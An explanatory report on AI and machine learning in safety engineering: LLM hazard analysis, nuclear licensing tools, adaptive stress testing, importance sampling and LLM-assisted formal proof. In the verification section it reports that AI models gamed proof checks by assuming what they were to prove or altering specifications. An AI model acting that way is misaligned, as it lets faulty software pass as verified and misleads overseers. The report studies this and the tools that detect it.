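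The most accurate model chose the right level in 53% of the test cases. On a measure that counts rare levels as heavily as common ones, the best score was only 0.261 out of 1. With three worked examples in the prompt, the models wrongly put 14.9% of the level A, B and C cases into QM. When Wu and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning, that rose to 41.0%, and for level C alone it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Moving a case from C to QM takes more than a one-point mistake, which would only lower it to B. Step-by-step reasoning still made several models more accurate overall. QM is common in the data, so a model can gain accuracy by choosing it too often, even though that is the dangerous kind of error.

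Training on past analyses may help more than better prompts. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) compares LLMs with seven human experts on preliminary security risk analysis, a field related to safety analysis. A general model classified 47% of the samples correctly in under a minute and did worse than the experts. After further training on a small set of examples, a model beat six of the seven experts on every accuracy measure. A company with a good archive of its own analyses might get similar gains, but the study tested classification and did not require models to find hazards nobody had listed.

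More favourable claims tend to rest on weaker evidence. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report high accuracy on real STPA models in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, but they built the software they tested. The workflows in Liang and Sin's *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (2026) can generate about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin did not validate these rows against industrial studies, because few are available. Checking 200 rows at three minutes each would take an engineer ten hours.

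These studies don't compare engineers who use an LLM with similar engineers who don't, which is the comparison a plant manager would most want. Checking a draft row by row can remove invented hazards, but it does little to reveal missing ones. Suppose a team of engineers misses 10% of hazards and an LLM misses 40%, independently of each other. If each writes a list and the team merges them, the merged list misses only 4%. If the team only corrects the LLM's list, the share of missing hazards could be much closer to 40%. It therefore seems safer for engineers to write their own list before they see the LLM's.

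The software around the model needs checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of an LLM-based hazard analysis tool. It identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls, reports issued with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the whole analysis.

### Looking for gaps in safety cases

Engineers can also give an LLM a finished safety case and ask what is wrong with it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the pump, one claim might be that cooling continues if the grid fails, supported by a successful test of the transfer switch. A reason to doubt such an argument is called a defeater. For example, staff may have run the test with the pump off, so the switch never carried the full current.

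Using a language model to find objections to a safety case, known as defeaters, is less risky than using it for drafting, because the engineers have already done their own thinking and a bad objection mostly wastes time. It becomes risky if they take a short list of objections as proof that the case is sound. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes LLM tools for finding defeaters as promising, but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison that found LLM output "relatively good" but not good enough to certify mission-critical systems without people. It proposes training a smaller language model on expert ratings to grade the objections an LLM has written. That could help with a long list, but it would not identify objections missing from the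 list.

Weak objections can do harm as well. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make an argument look better tested than it is. An LLM can write fifty easy objections in a minute, and a safety case that answers all fifty may look impressive. The paper recommends that reviewers record why they included each defeater, what they assumed and how serious it would be. This matters most when they dismiss a defeater, because the record lets others check their reasoning.

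### What US nuclear plants use

Nuclear plants produce a great deal of paperwork, and their operators have adopted LLMs quickly. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) cites an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum report that companies had offered AI to nearly all of the 94 US reactors that year and that most had accepted.

The most widely offered tool is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant. Atomic Canyon (2026), a Californian company, launched it across the US nuclear fleet on 18 August after a six-month pilot. The company developed NIVA with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. One part answers questions from regulations, standards and technical reports, and another searches records of past events by meaning as well as keyword. A third part, for troubleshooting,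 is still in development. The search models were trained on more than 53 million pages of Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) data, as World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports.

NIVA's answers cite the original records, so staff can check them. This is good protection against invented facts, but it doesn't help staff find relevant records that the search missed. Neither Atomic Canyon's announcement nor EPRI's slides from an NRC symposium in March, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), give a rate of wrong or missed answers. According to a note on the slides, all the screenshots show unverified output. Atomic Canyon, the vendor, says that users have already seen benefits but gives no figure. Other companies give figures, though not about safety. For example, the reactor developer NuScale expects AI tools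 to cut search times by up to 80%, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

A search tool could still plausibly improve safety. It might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island find the earlier incident at Davis-Besse, but only if there had been a clear report on file and someone had thought to search for it.

AI also sorts condition reports, in which nuclear plant staff write down anything that goes wrong. These range from broken office chairs to leaks, and experienced employees spend tens of hours going through them, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, developed a sorting tool called MIRACLE. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such tools, because if 1% of reports are serious, a tool that labels every report as minor is 99% accurate. A plant should instead measure how many serious reports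 the tool labels as minor, and keep reading a random sample of the reports with that label.

Several companies want to use LLMs to draft nuclear licence applications. In one test, Idaho National Laboratory, Argonne National Laboratory, Microsoft and the startup Everstar used an AI tool to convert a long safety document into the format of a commercial licence application. The tool took one day to do work that usually takes experts four to six weeks, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S. Leverages AI to Make Nuclear Licensing More Accurate and Efficient*. It marked missing information, and a specialist who checked the result judged that it met professional standards. Everstar's tool produced chapter 5 of an application in a Department of Energy demonstration, which the American Nuclear Society describes as a proof of concept. Bill Gates, the founder of TerraPower, which is building a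 new kind of reactor in Wyoming, said in October 2026 that the company uses AI to check its plans and designs as well as to help with permits (Cowboy State Daily, *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026).

### Is the paperwork part of the safety?

The safety engineers Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf support nuclear power but oppose this use of AI. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published their report on efforts to speed up nuclear licensing, *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the institute argues that LLMs are wrong too often for work in which even very small errors can compromise safety.

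Their other objection would apply even to a perfect draft. In AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra says nuclear energy is safe "because we make it safe", and she credits the time that people spend on licensing and on learning from failures. On this view, an organisation comes to understand its risks by writing the documents. An engineer who has to show that the pump's two power supplies are independent will go and look at the cables, but may not do so when approving a paragraph that says they are.

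Guerra and Khlaaf cite Three Mile Island, where the investigation found that analysing equipment was not enough, because poor training and missing information in the control room had made the accident worse. This finding supports their view that people need to understand the plant, but it does not show that people gain that understanding by drafting documents.

The industry replies that engineers review everything. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI can get "between 70 and 90%" of the way, but that the expert has to check the result and remains responsible for it. He also says faster drafting leaves more time to develop and test safety measures. Microsoft's Nelli Babayan describes the company's licensing drafts as "created for human refinement", according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear AI script*.

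Review is a reasonable way to catch errors that are visible on the page, but it does less to address the worry about engineers' understanding. Harter's percentages are an estimate from experience, and the remaining 10% to 30% may well be the facts that somebody has to find out at the plant. Converting a finished safety analysis into another format probably teaches an engineer little, so little is lost if an LLM does it. More is probably lost if an LLM decides how the pump could fail, because the thinking in that task is hard to separate from the writing.

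Companies may not spend the time saved on safety either. Guerra and Khlaaf note that a presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months, whether or not the design has a safety record. Under that kind of pressure, a company could use faster drafting to finish sooner instead of testing more. To measure how LLM drafting affects engineers' understanding, researchers could have some engineers write an analysis and others review an LLM's draft of it, then ask both groups a few months later to find faults planted in a change to the design.

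## Searching simulations for rare failures

A hazard analysis covers only the hazards that people or language models identify. Engineers can also look for hazards by simulating a design in many situations and studying the runs that end in failure. But a good design fails so rarely that nearly all runs show it working normally. Researchers therefore use machine learning to steer simulations towards failures, and a statistical method called importance sampling to estimate how often those failures would occur.

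### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

An engineer who sees a system run for n hours without failing can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, therefore takes about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies side by side would cut this to 340 years. If one copy fails during the test, even by chance, the total required rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

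Two 1993 papers applied this kind of reasoning to software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. Ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce one failure. Faster testing helps only if the system receives its inputs slowly. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the first failure should appear after about 16 days. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would be no faster than running the system normally, and somebody also has to check that each output is right.

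Butler and Finelli also looked at whether engineers could fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

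Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. Other evidence, such as a good record for similar products, can justify more confidence, but then very little of that confidence comes from the test. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

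According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Mathematical proof avoids the long testing times but has other difficulties.

### A program that learns to cause failures

In adaptive stress testing, a learning program tries to make the system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the method, which uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program (the agent) learns which choices earn the highest score. The agent controls whatever the simulation would normally leave to chance, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the behaviour of other drivers. Engineers call these disturbances. A search works as follows:

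1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation, such as two aircraft flying towards each other.
2. At each time step the agent chooses a disturbance and the system responds to it. The agent's score changes by the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so a freak gust costs far more than an ordinary one.
3. If the run ends in a failure, the agent earns a bonus. If it doesn't, the agent loses points according to how far the run was from failure, for example the smallest distance between the two aircraft.
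4. The agent updates its estimates of which choices lead to high scores and tries again, often thousands of times.
5. The search returns the run with the highest score. If that run contains a failure, it is the most probable path to failure that the search has found.

The penalties use logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a drone can crash after one violent gust with a probability of 0.001, or after three strong gusts in a row with a probability of 0.05 each. The penalty for the single gust is 6.9 points. The penalty for the three gusts is 3.0 points each, or 9.0 in total, and their combined probability is 0.000125. The lower penalty steers the agent toward the single gust, which is eight times more likely.

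Probability matters because almost any system will fail if its surroundings are hostile enough. An oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and a search that returned only such cases would be little use to a designer. The penalty for missing a failure by a wide margin guides the agent early in a search, when nearly every run ends safely. Without it, the agent couldn't distinguish a harmless run from a near-crash.

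The agent can also work without seeing the system's internal state. Simulators generate chance events from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same events. Lee and colleagues let the agent choose the seeds, so it could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

### Stress-testing ACAS X

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that tracks nearby traffic and tells the pilot to climb, descend or stay level, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. In the 2010s the FAA was developing a replacement, ACAS X. Lee and colleagues, who were part of the validation team, used adaptive stress testing on prototypes.

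A failure meant two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 between three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. The aircraft started on courses likely to bring them close together, and the search then looked for the worst plausible behaviour, so these rates are not estimates of the risk in real flight. On large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS.

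The details of the failures were more useful than the count. In several encounters, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond, so a pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. In another failure, three aircraft were involved. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, deciding which one climbs and which descends, so each of the three could receive contradictory messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and closed in on one another without gaining any vertical separation. No equipment had broken, so a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would probably have missed this. However, the search only confirmed a weakness that the developers already knew about.

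Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the agent for making one fail while the other stayed safe. They searched 2,700 encounters for each of the two outcomes. The agent found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed, spread across 10 encounters, and 39 paths on which only TCAS failed, spread across 22 encounters. Such comparisons are valuable when engineers replace a trusted system, because the new system can be safer overall and still fail in situations the old one handled. For example, ACAS X gives its instructions later to avoid unnecessary alerts, and this delay sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018.

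### Estimating how often a failure happens

Importance sampling can estimate how likely failure is overall, whereas adaptive stress testing only finds a likely failure. Engineers make dangerous conditions more common in the simulation than in reality, then give each failure less weight to correct for this. If a gust occurs once in 1,000 flights but the simulation produces it in one run out of ten, a crash caused by that gust counts as a hundredth of a crash.

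Let p(x) be the real probability of a sequence of disturbances x, and q(x) the probability that the altered simulation produces it. After N runs, the estimated probability of failure is

P ≈ (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ended in failure and 0 if it didn't. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a paper on testing automated vehicles, calls the weight p/q the likelihood ratio. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

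Suppose a system fails once in a million runs and engineers want to estimate this rate to within about 10%. With plain simulation, the relative error after N runs is about 1/√(NP), where P is the failure rate, so they need 1/(0.000001 × 0.1²), or 100 million runs. Suppose instead that the altered simulation fails 10% of the time and every failure has the same weight, which must then be 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. The relative error is now √(0.9/(0.1 × N)), or 3/√N, which falls to 10% after 900 runs. About 90 of those runs would fail, giving an estimated failure rate of 90 × 0.00001/900, or one in a million.

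In practice, the weights are never all the same, and the method can go badly wrong if the altered simulation rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose the real risk is one in a million, and nine-tenths of it comes from ice on a sensor. The altered simulation concentrates on gusts, so it produces an icing failure only once in ten million runs. An engineer who does 900 runs will almost certainly see only gust failures and estimate the risk at one in ten million, which is ten times too low, and nothing in the results would look wrong. If one icing failure did occur, its weight would be 9, and the estimate would jump to about one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which uses importance sampling to study rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. Engineers can address it by combining several altered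 simulations, each aimed at a different kind of failure, but they can aim only at the kinds they have already found.

### Teaching simulated traffic to be dangerous

Crashes are also rare for self-driving cars. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) say that showing a car is safe in ordinary traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles. They trained the other vehicles in a simulation to drive normally most of the time and occasionally make a hostile move, such as cutting in. Because the hostile moves were few, the test needed less mileage and still gave an unbiased estimate of the crash rate.

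Training such traffic is hard because the learning program also has very few crashes to learn from. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* adds that importance sampling weights can vary so much in complicated scenarios that the method becomes very inefficient, so many approaches handle only short scenes with a few vehicles.

Feng, Sun and colleagues proposed a solution called dense reinforcement learning in *Nature* in March 2023. Suppose a simulated drive has 10,000 time steps, and in only 20 of them is another vehicle close enough to matter. The method removes the other 9,980 steps, joins the remaining 20, and trains the program only on those. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), which uses a similar method, explains that the reward for causing a crash passes back along the shortened sequence, so the program can learn which earlier moves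 led to the crash.

The work came from the University of Michigan, whose test centre for automated vehicles, Mcity, says the method makes testing much cheaper. CCAT, a transport research centre that helped to fund the study, says Mcity's simulations use data from sensors that record how cars and pedestrians move at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit. This gives the simulated drivers a realistic starting point, but their normal behaviour reflects two Michigan cities, so a crash rate estimated in this traffic may not hold in Mumbai or on an icy mountain road.

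### Results on a commercial truck

Until recently, researchers had tried these methods mostly on simple driving programs from universities. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy et al., 2026) applied two of them to the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, funded the work and employs three of the nine authors.

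In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while random errors distort the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. The first method was adaptive stress testing. The second used a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators, to generate sequences of sensor errors. It started with 500 random sequences, kept the 30% that brought the truck closest to a collision, trained on those, and repeated the process with new sequences. Warner and colleagues first trained each method on 1,000 runs, then tested it on 300 more:

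| Method | Test runs | Runs that ended in a collision | Computing time | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% | 26 hours | None found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | 5.5 hours | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | 3.9 hours | $0.52 |

By the 3/n rule, 2,000 runs without a collision show only that the collision rate in this scenario is probably below 0.15%, or about one collision per 670 cut-ins. Plain simulation took about 47 seconds per run. At that speed, the 100 million runs in the importance-sampling example would take one machine about 150 years and cost $1.6 million. Doing 900 runs would take 12 hours and cost $14, plus the time and cost of training the sampler.

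Adaptive stress testing found about 280 collisions and the diffusion model found nine, but those from adaptive stress testing depended on much less likely sensor errors. The average log-probability of its error sequences was −2,870, against −1,491 for the diffusion model. If the sequences were about equally long, a typical collision from adaptive stress testing was less likely by a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹. It also tended to find the same kind of collision repeatedly, a common problem called mode collapse. The diffusion model's collisions were more varied and about as probable as ordinary simulated runs, so they may be more useful to an engineer despite being fewer.

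In four of the nine failures, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. Better decisions by the driving software might have prevented the other five. The same 300 runs also produced ten near misses.

Warner and colleagues then looked for patterns in the collisions from adaptive stress testing and sorted them into three groups. Feeding each group's typical error pattern back into the simulator caused collisions in every scenario they tried. Engineers could use such patterns to check whether a repair works. The researchers used only one simulator and one type of manoeuvre, and they did not test whether the collisions would also occur on a road.

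Other recent work is more theoretical. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a similar method for a simulated car at a four-way intersection. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) argues that steering a diffusion model towards dangerous scenarios is mathematically a form of importance sampling. That could eventually let engineers find failures and estimate their rate with the same tool, whereas the diffusion model in the truck study found collisions but did not yield a collision rate.

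### What a search can miss

If adaptive stress testing finds no failure, either none exists or the search missed it. Lee and colleagues say they could not tell which was true of the encounters where their search found no failure. Finding the most probable failure also isn't enough to determine the overall risk. If the most likely path to failure has a probability of one in a billion, and 100,000 other paths have a probability of one in a trillion each, the other paths together are 100 times more likely than the first.

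Fixing the failures a search finds should make a system safer, but it doesn't show how safe the system has become. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and they regard stress testing of software as more of a debugging aid than a way to measure dependability. Importance sampling does estimate the failure rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a version that also bounds the estimate's likely error after a given number of runs. But the estimate is of the failure rate in the simulator, with the disturbances that engineers chose to include.

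That choice can hide ordinary faults. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different moments are independent, and Warner and colleagues score sensor errors in the same way, but real errors often persist. Suppose a sensor has a 16% chance at each step of placing the other vehicle more than one standard deviation too far to the left. If the steps are independent, the chance of this happening 100 times in a row is about 10⁻⁸⁰, so the search treats it as practically impossible. But a slightly misaligned sensor would make this error continually, which amounts to a common-cause failure spread over time. This matters for the truck because Warner and colleagues found that a collision required errors biased to the left. Some of the collisions that look extremely improbable in their study could therefore be quite likely in a truck with a badly fitted sensor.

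A simulator can also hide some failures and make others look too likely. In the ACAS X simulations, the sensors had no noise and the pilots followed every instruction perfectly after a response delay, so the search could not find a failure caused by a pilot ignoring an instruction. But the simulator also left out the early warnings that real pilots get about nearby traffic, which made sudden swerves towards another aircraft look more likely than they are.

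When a simulation estimates a very low failure rate, even a small chance that the simulator is wrong can add more risk than the estimate itself. Suppose a simulation puts the failure rate at one in a billion per hour, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it leaves out something that causes a failure every 100,000 hours. That possibility adds 0.001 × 0.00001, or ten in a billion, so the overall risk is about eleven times the estimate. More runs of the same simulation would not reduce the added risk. The full-system tests of Ariane 5 left out the real guidance units, so no search of those simulations could have found the fault in the units' software.

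Engineers can reduce this doubt by checking the simulator against real events that happen often enough to count. If the simulator predicts one emergency stop in every 1,000 cut-ins and trucks on the road make five, engineers have little reason to trust its estimate for collisions. They can also recreate some of the failures on a test track, with a foam target in place of the other vehicle, to see whether the real truck fails in the same way.

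## Proving and repairing critical software with AI

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that software meets a written specification. The proof can cover every possible input, whereas simulations and tests examine one run at a time. Engineers have verified only a few programs this way, because the proofs can take experts years to write. Language models are now greatly reducing that effort. They help less with deciding what to prove, and if the specification is wrong, a proof can make a dangerous program look safe.

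### A small specification and its proof

Suppose a guidance program has to store a whole number x in a format that holds nothing above 32,767 or below −32,768. This is the kind of conversion that failed on Ariane 5. A programmer writes a function that replaces larger numbers with 32,767 and smaller ones with −32,768, and returns all others unchanged. The specification has two clauses:

1. The result is always between −32,768 and 32,767.
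2. If x is already in that range, the result equals x.

The claim that the code satisfies both clauses for every x is a proof obligation. The proof has three cases. If x is above 32,767, the code returns 32,767, which satisfies clause 1, and clause 2 does not apply. The same reasoning works for x below −32,768. Otherwise x is in range and the code returns x, which satisfies both clauses.

If x is a 64-bit number, testing every value at a billion per second would take about 585 years. If the programmer mistypes the first comparison so that the code replaces only numbers above 32,768, it returns 32,768 unchanged, which violates clause 1. A test would find this mistake only by trying that exact number. The proof fails at once, because "x is at most 32,768" does not imply "x is at most 32,767".

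Many functions also have a precondition, a condition that must hold whenever the function is called. The function's proof may assume the precondition, but it must be proved at every place the program calls the function. The Ariane programmers made this kind of assumption, that the number would stay small, and nobody had to prove it again for the new rocket.

### How a model searches for a proof

Engineers write long proofs in programs called proof assistants, such as Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). A language model can work with one in a loop:

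1. The proof assistant displays the goal, which is the statement still to be proved.
2. The model proposes a step or a whole proof.
3. The assistant checks the proposal. If it is valid, the goal becomes simpler or disappears.
4. If it is invalid, the assistant returns an error message and the open goal, and the model tries again.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) gives a simple example of how a proof checker's feedback can help a model correct a proof. The model has to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", and it tries to prove Q by citing the fact P. The checker rejects this, identifies the line and shows that Q is still unproved. The model can then cite Q instead.

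The checker accepts only steps that follow from a fixed set of logical rules, so a wrong step cannot pass, however convincing the model's explanation sounds. This depends on the checker being sound, meaning it never accepts an invalid proof. Isabelle's designers therefore kept the part of the program that people have to trust as small as possible, according to seL4's page on its proofs.

When a sound proof checker tests each step a model proposes, the model's mistakes mostly waste computing time. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, examined 241 theorems that their system failed to prove. The system had proposed 7.77 million steps for them. About 3.3 million of these steps cited facts that were not available in that context, and the proof checker, Isabelle, rejected them all. In a hazard analysis, an engineer would have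 to find such errors by hand.

However, the checker only confirms the statement in the file, and a model can change that statement. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 broke the rules in 14% of tasks, for example by assuming what it was supposed to prove or by altering a specification. The rate was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2% for GPT-5. When the models had a tool that detects such changes, every model's rate fell below 1.5%. Kan and colleagues' system blocks edits that add assumptions, and it checks that every original theorem is still there and unaltered.

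### Re-proving seL4 and other verified systems

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so that a fault in a car's entertainment system can't spread to the brakes. The original proof covered roughly 10,000 lines of code, ran to more than 100,000 lines, and took about 20 person-years. Engineers also have to update the proof when they change the kernel.

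A typical theorem is that if the kernel swaps two valid permission records, no record ends up pointing to the wrong place in memory. The human proof has three steps. When He and colleagues gave this theorem to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both failed to prove it, even after several rounds of error messages. Researchers have since tried training small models on seL4's proofs and giving larger models better tools.

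Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, took the first approach with AutoReal-Prover, a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. It proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67%). Small models trained by He and colleagues instead proposed one step at a time, while conventional tools found counterexamples and finished easy goals. The best version proved 77.6% of its test theorems. Yang and colleagues gave larger models tasks from verified systems written in the programming language Rust, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 81% at an average cost of $5.61 per task.

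| Study | What the test contained | What help the model had | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All 660 theorems in ten seL4 files, one for each category of proof | The definitions and lemmas used in the human proof, and up to 256 attempts | 51.67% |
| He and colleagues | About 3,000 seL4 theorems, most picked at random and 852 from parts of the project left out of training | Training on 26,081 other seL4 theorems, and conventional proof tools | 77.6% |
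| Yang and colleagues | 849 functions from eight Rust systems, including operating systems and storage | Statements of the helper lemmas, a standard library and the checker | 81% |

These percentages are not comparable. The third test uses different software and a different proof language, in which an automatic prover fills in many small steps. Even on seL4, scores depend heavily on which theorems are chosen. Selene, an earlier method, proved 27% of the seL4 theorems in its own test but only 5.6% of those in He and colleagues' test. Scores also depend on the number of attempts, and AutoReal-Prover's falls to 37% with five attempts per theorem.

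Counting theorems also overstates the work saved, because the easy ones have short proofs. The theorems that He and colleagues' system proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. Where the human proof was longer than ten lines, the system succeeded about 20% of the time. He and colleagues estimate that it would cut experts' proof-writing by 79.8%, but that average gives a one-line proof the same weight as a very long one. For seL4, the share of work saved is probably closer to 36%.

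Re-proving a known theorem also leaves out much of the original work. Experts had already stated the theorems, found the helper lemmas and fixed the bugs that made earlier versions unprovable. Verification teams also often restructure code to make it easier to prove. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models can break a whole project's goal down into the right specification for each function. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved only 37% of the tasks in their hardest project. It often failed because it could not find a suitable invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every later step preserves.

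### Software that had no finished proof

More recent models do much better at re-proving. Kan and colleagues removed the proofs of 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Claude Opus 4.7 re-proved them all in about 380 hours, 79% on the first attempt. It also took under two hours to prove 72 Iris lemmas that had no proof in Lean, but their counterparts in Rocq had published proofs, so this was partly a test of translation.

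Yang and colleagues found a better test in Atmosphere, an operating system whose developers had not finished their proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 33 of the 35 missing proofs. It also pointed out five specifications that the developers agreed were faulty. One was that if you remove the first item from a list, the rest of the list does not contain that item. This is false for a list such as (1, 1), so the model suggested requiring that the list have no duplicates. Human help still mattered. The developers had already written parts of 17 of the proofs, and the model finished 16 of these but could prove only six from scratch.

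In September 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* described a new proof of xv6, a small teaching operating system, that covers the actual bytes of the compiled kernel. AI agents helped write the proofs and some of the intermediate specifications, but the researchers designed the overall plan, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. The proof shows that the kernel does not crash and that a few programs run correctly on it. It does not yet show that every program keeps making progress. That would be a serious gap in a flight-control computer, because a computer that stops responding can be as dangerous as one that crashes.

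Other projects prove only the most important part of the software. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) describes an AI-built interpreter, a program that runs other programs, with a proved core inside an unproved outer layer. The whole interpreter passed all 265 tests and ran for 12 hours on automatically generated inputs without crashing. These results are encouraging, but testing is still the only evidence that the outer layer works correctly.

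The saving may be smaller for a team that would not otherwise write proofs. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes writing specifications for a small logic program and leaving the code and proofs to an AI agent. This was much faster than writing the proofs by hand, but he thinks he could have finished sooner by programming without proofs. He forgot parts of a 50-line specification, and the agent altered specifications and assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove. He ended up with a proof file of more than 7,000 lines that he did not understand. This was one person's experience with one program, but it fits Guerra and Khlaaf's worry that engineers lose their understanding of a system when AI does the writing.

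### Finding and repairing defects

Most software has no written specification, and without one it can't be proved correct. AI can still look for defects. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines language models with a bounded model checker, a tool that examines every possible run of a program up to a set number of steps.

In one example, a function reads four bytes of memory without checking that four bytes are there. A language model first generates a precondition that is too weak, and the checker finds a case in which the function reads too far. No other part of the program causes this case, so the model strengthens the precondition to require four readable bytes, and the system does not report a bug. The checker confirms that the function is safe under the new precondition, then checks the functions that call it.

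The system found confirmed defects in open-source libraries that had already been through heavy automated testing. A result with no defects is weaker than a full proof, because a defect may appear only after more steps than the checker examined.

False reports waste the time of people who maintain open-source software, many of them volunteers. If 90 of a project's 100 reports are wrong and each false one takes half an hour to dismiss, its maintainers lose 45 hours. Sun and colleagues' system tries to reproduce each failure by running the program, which moves some of that work to the computer. Maintainers still have to decide whether a defect matters and whether a proposed repair is right. For example, a repair might stop a crash by returning zero when a sensor message is too short, but the rest of the program would then treat zero as a real measurement. So engineers need to repeat the tests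 and proofs on the repaired program. Updating proofs after a change is tedious for people, and Spiwack found AI agents rather good at it.

### What the proof takes for granted

Proofs seem to prevent bugs in practice. CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, has a proof of correctness. seL4 cites a study that searched C compilers for bugs and found one type of bug in all of them except CompCert.

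Every proof has assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the hardware must work correctly, be free from tampering and run within its operating conditions. The proofs also assume that the start-up code, some hand-written low-level code and the management of certain fast memories are correct. The original proof assumed the compiler was correct too, but a later proof covers the compiled program directly and removes that assumption, at least at moderate levels of optimisation.

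Backup hardware is therefore still needed after a proof, but the proof can make it more useful. With the values used for the two cooling pumps (p = 0.001 and β = 0.1), a pair of identical computers fails about once in 10,000 missions. If software bugs were the only shared cause of failure and a proof eliminated them, the pair would fail about once in 1.2 million missions.

Even if redundant units were proven to meet their specification, an error in that specification could still make them all fail. Such a proof would not have saved Ariane 5, because the specification for its guidance units included the rule that shut them down. A specification also describes numbers in a computer, while safety depends on what those numbers represent. Software can process an airspeed reading exactly as specified even when the reading is wrong because ice has blocked the sensor. Proposals for AI with mathematical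 safety guarantees face a larger version of this problem, since they need a specification of the world in which the AI acts.

### When AI writes the specification too

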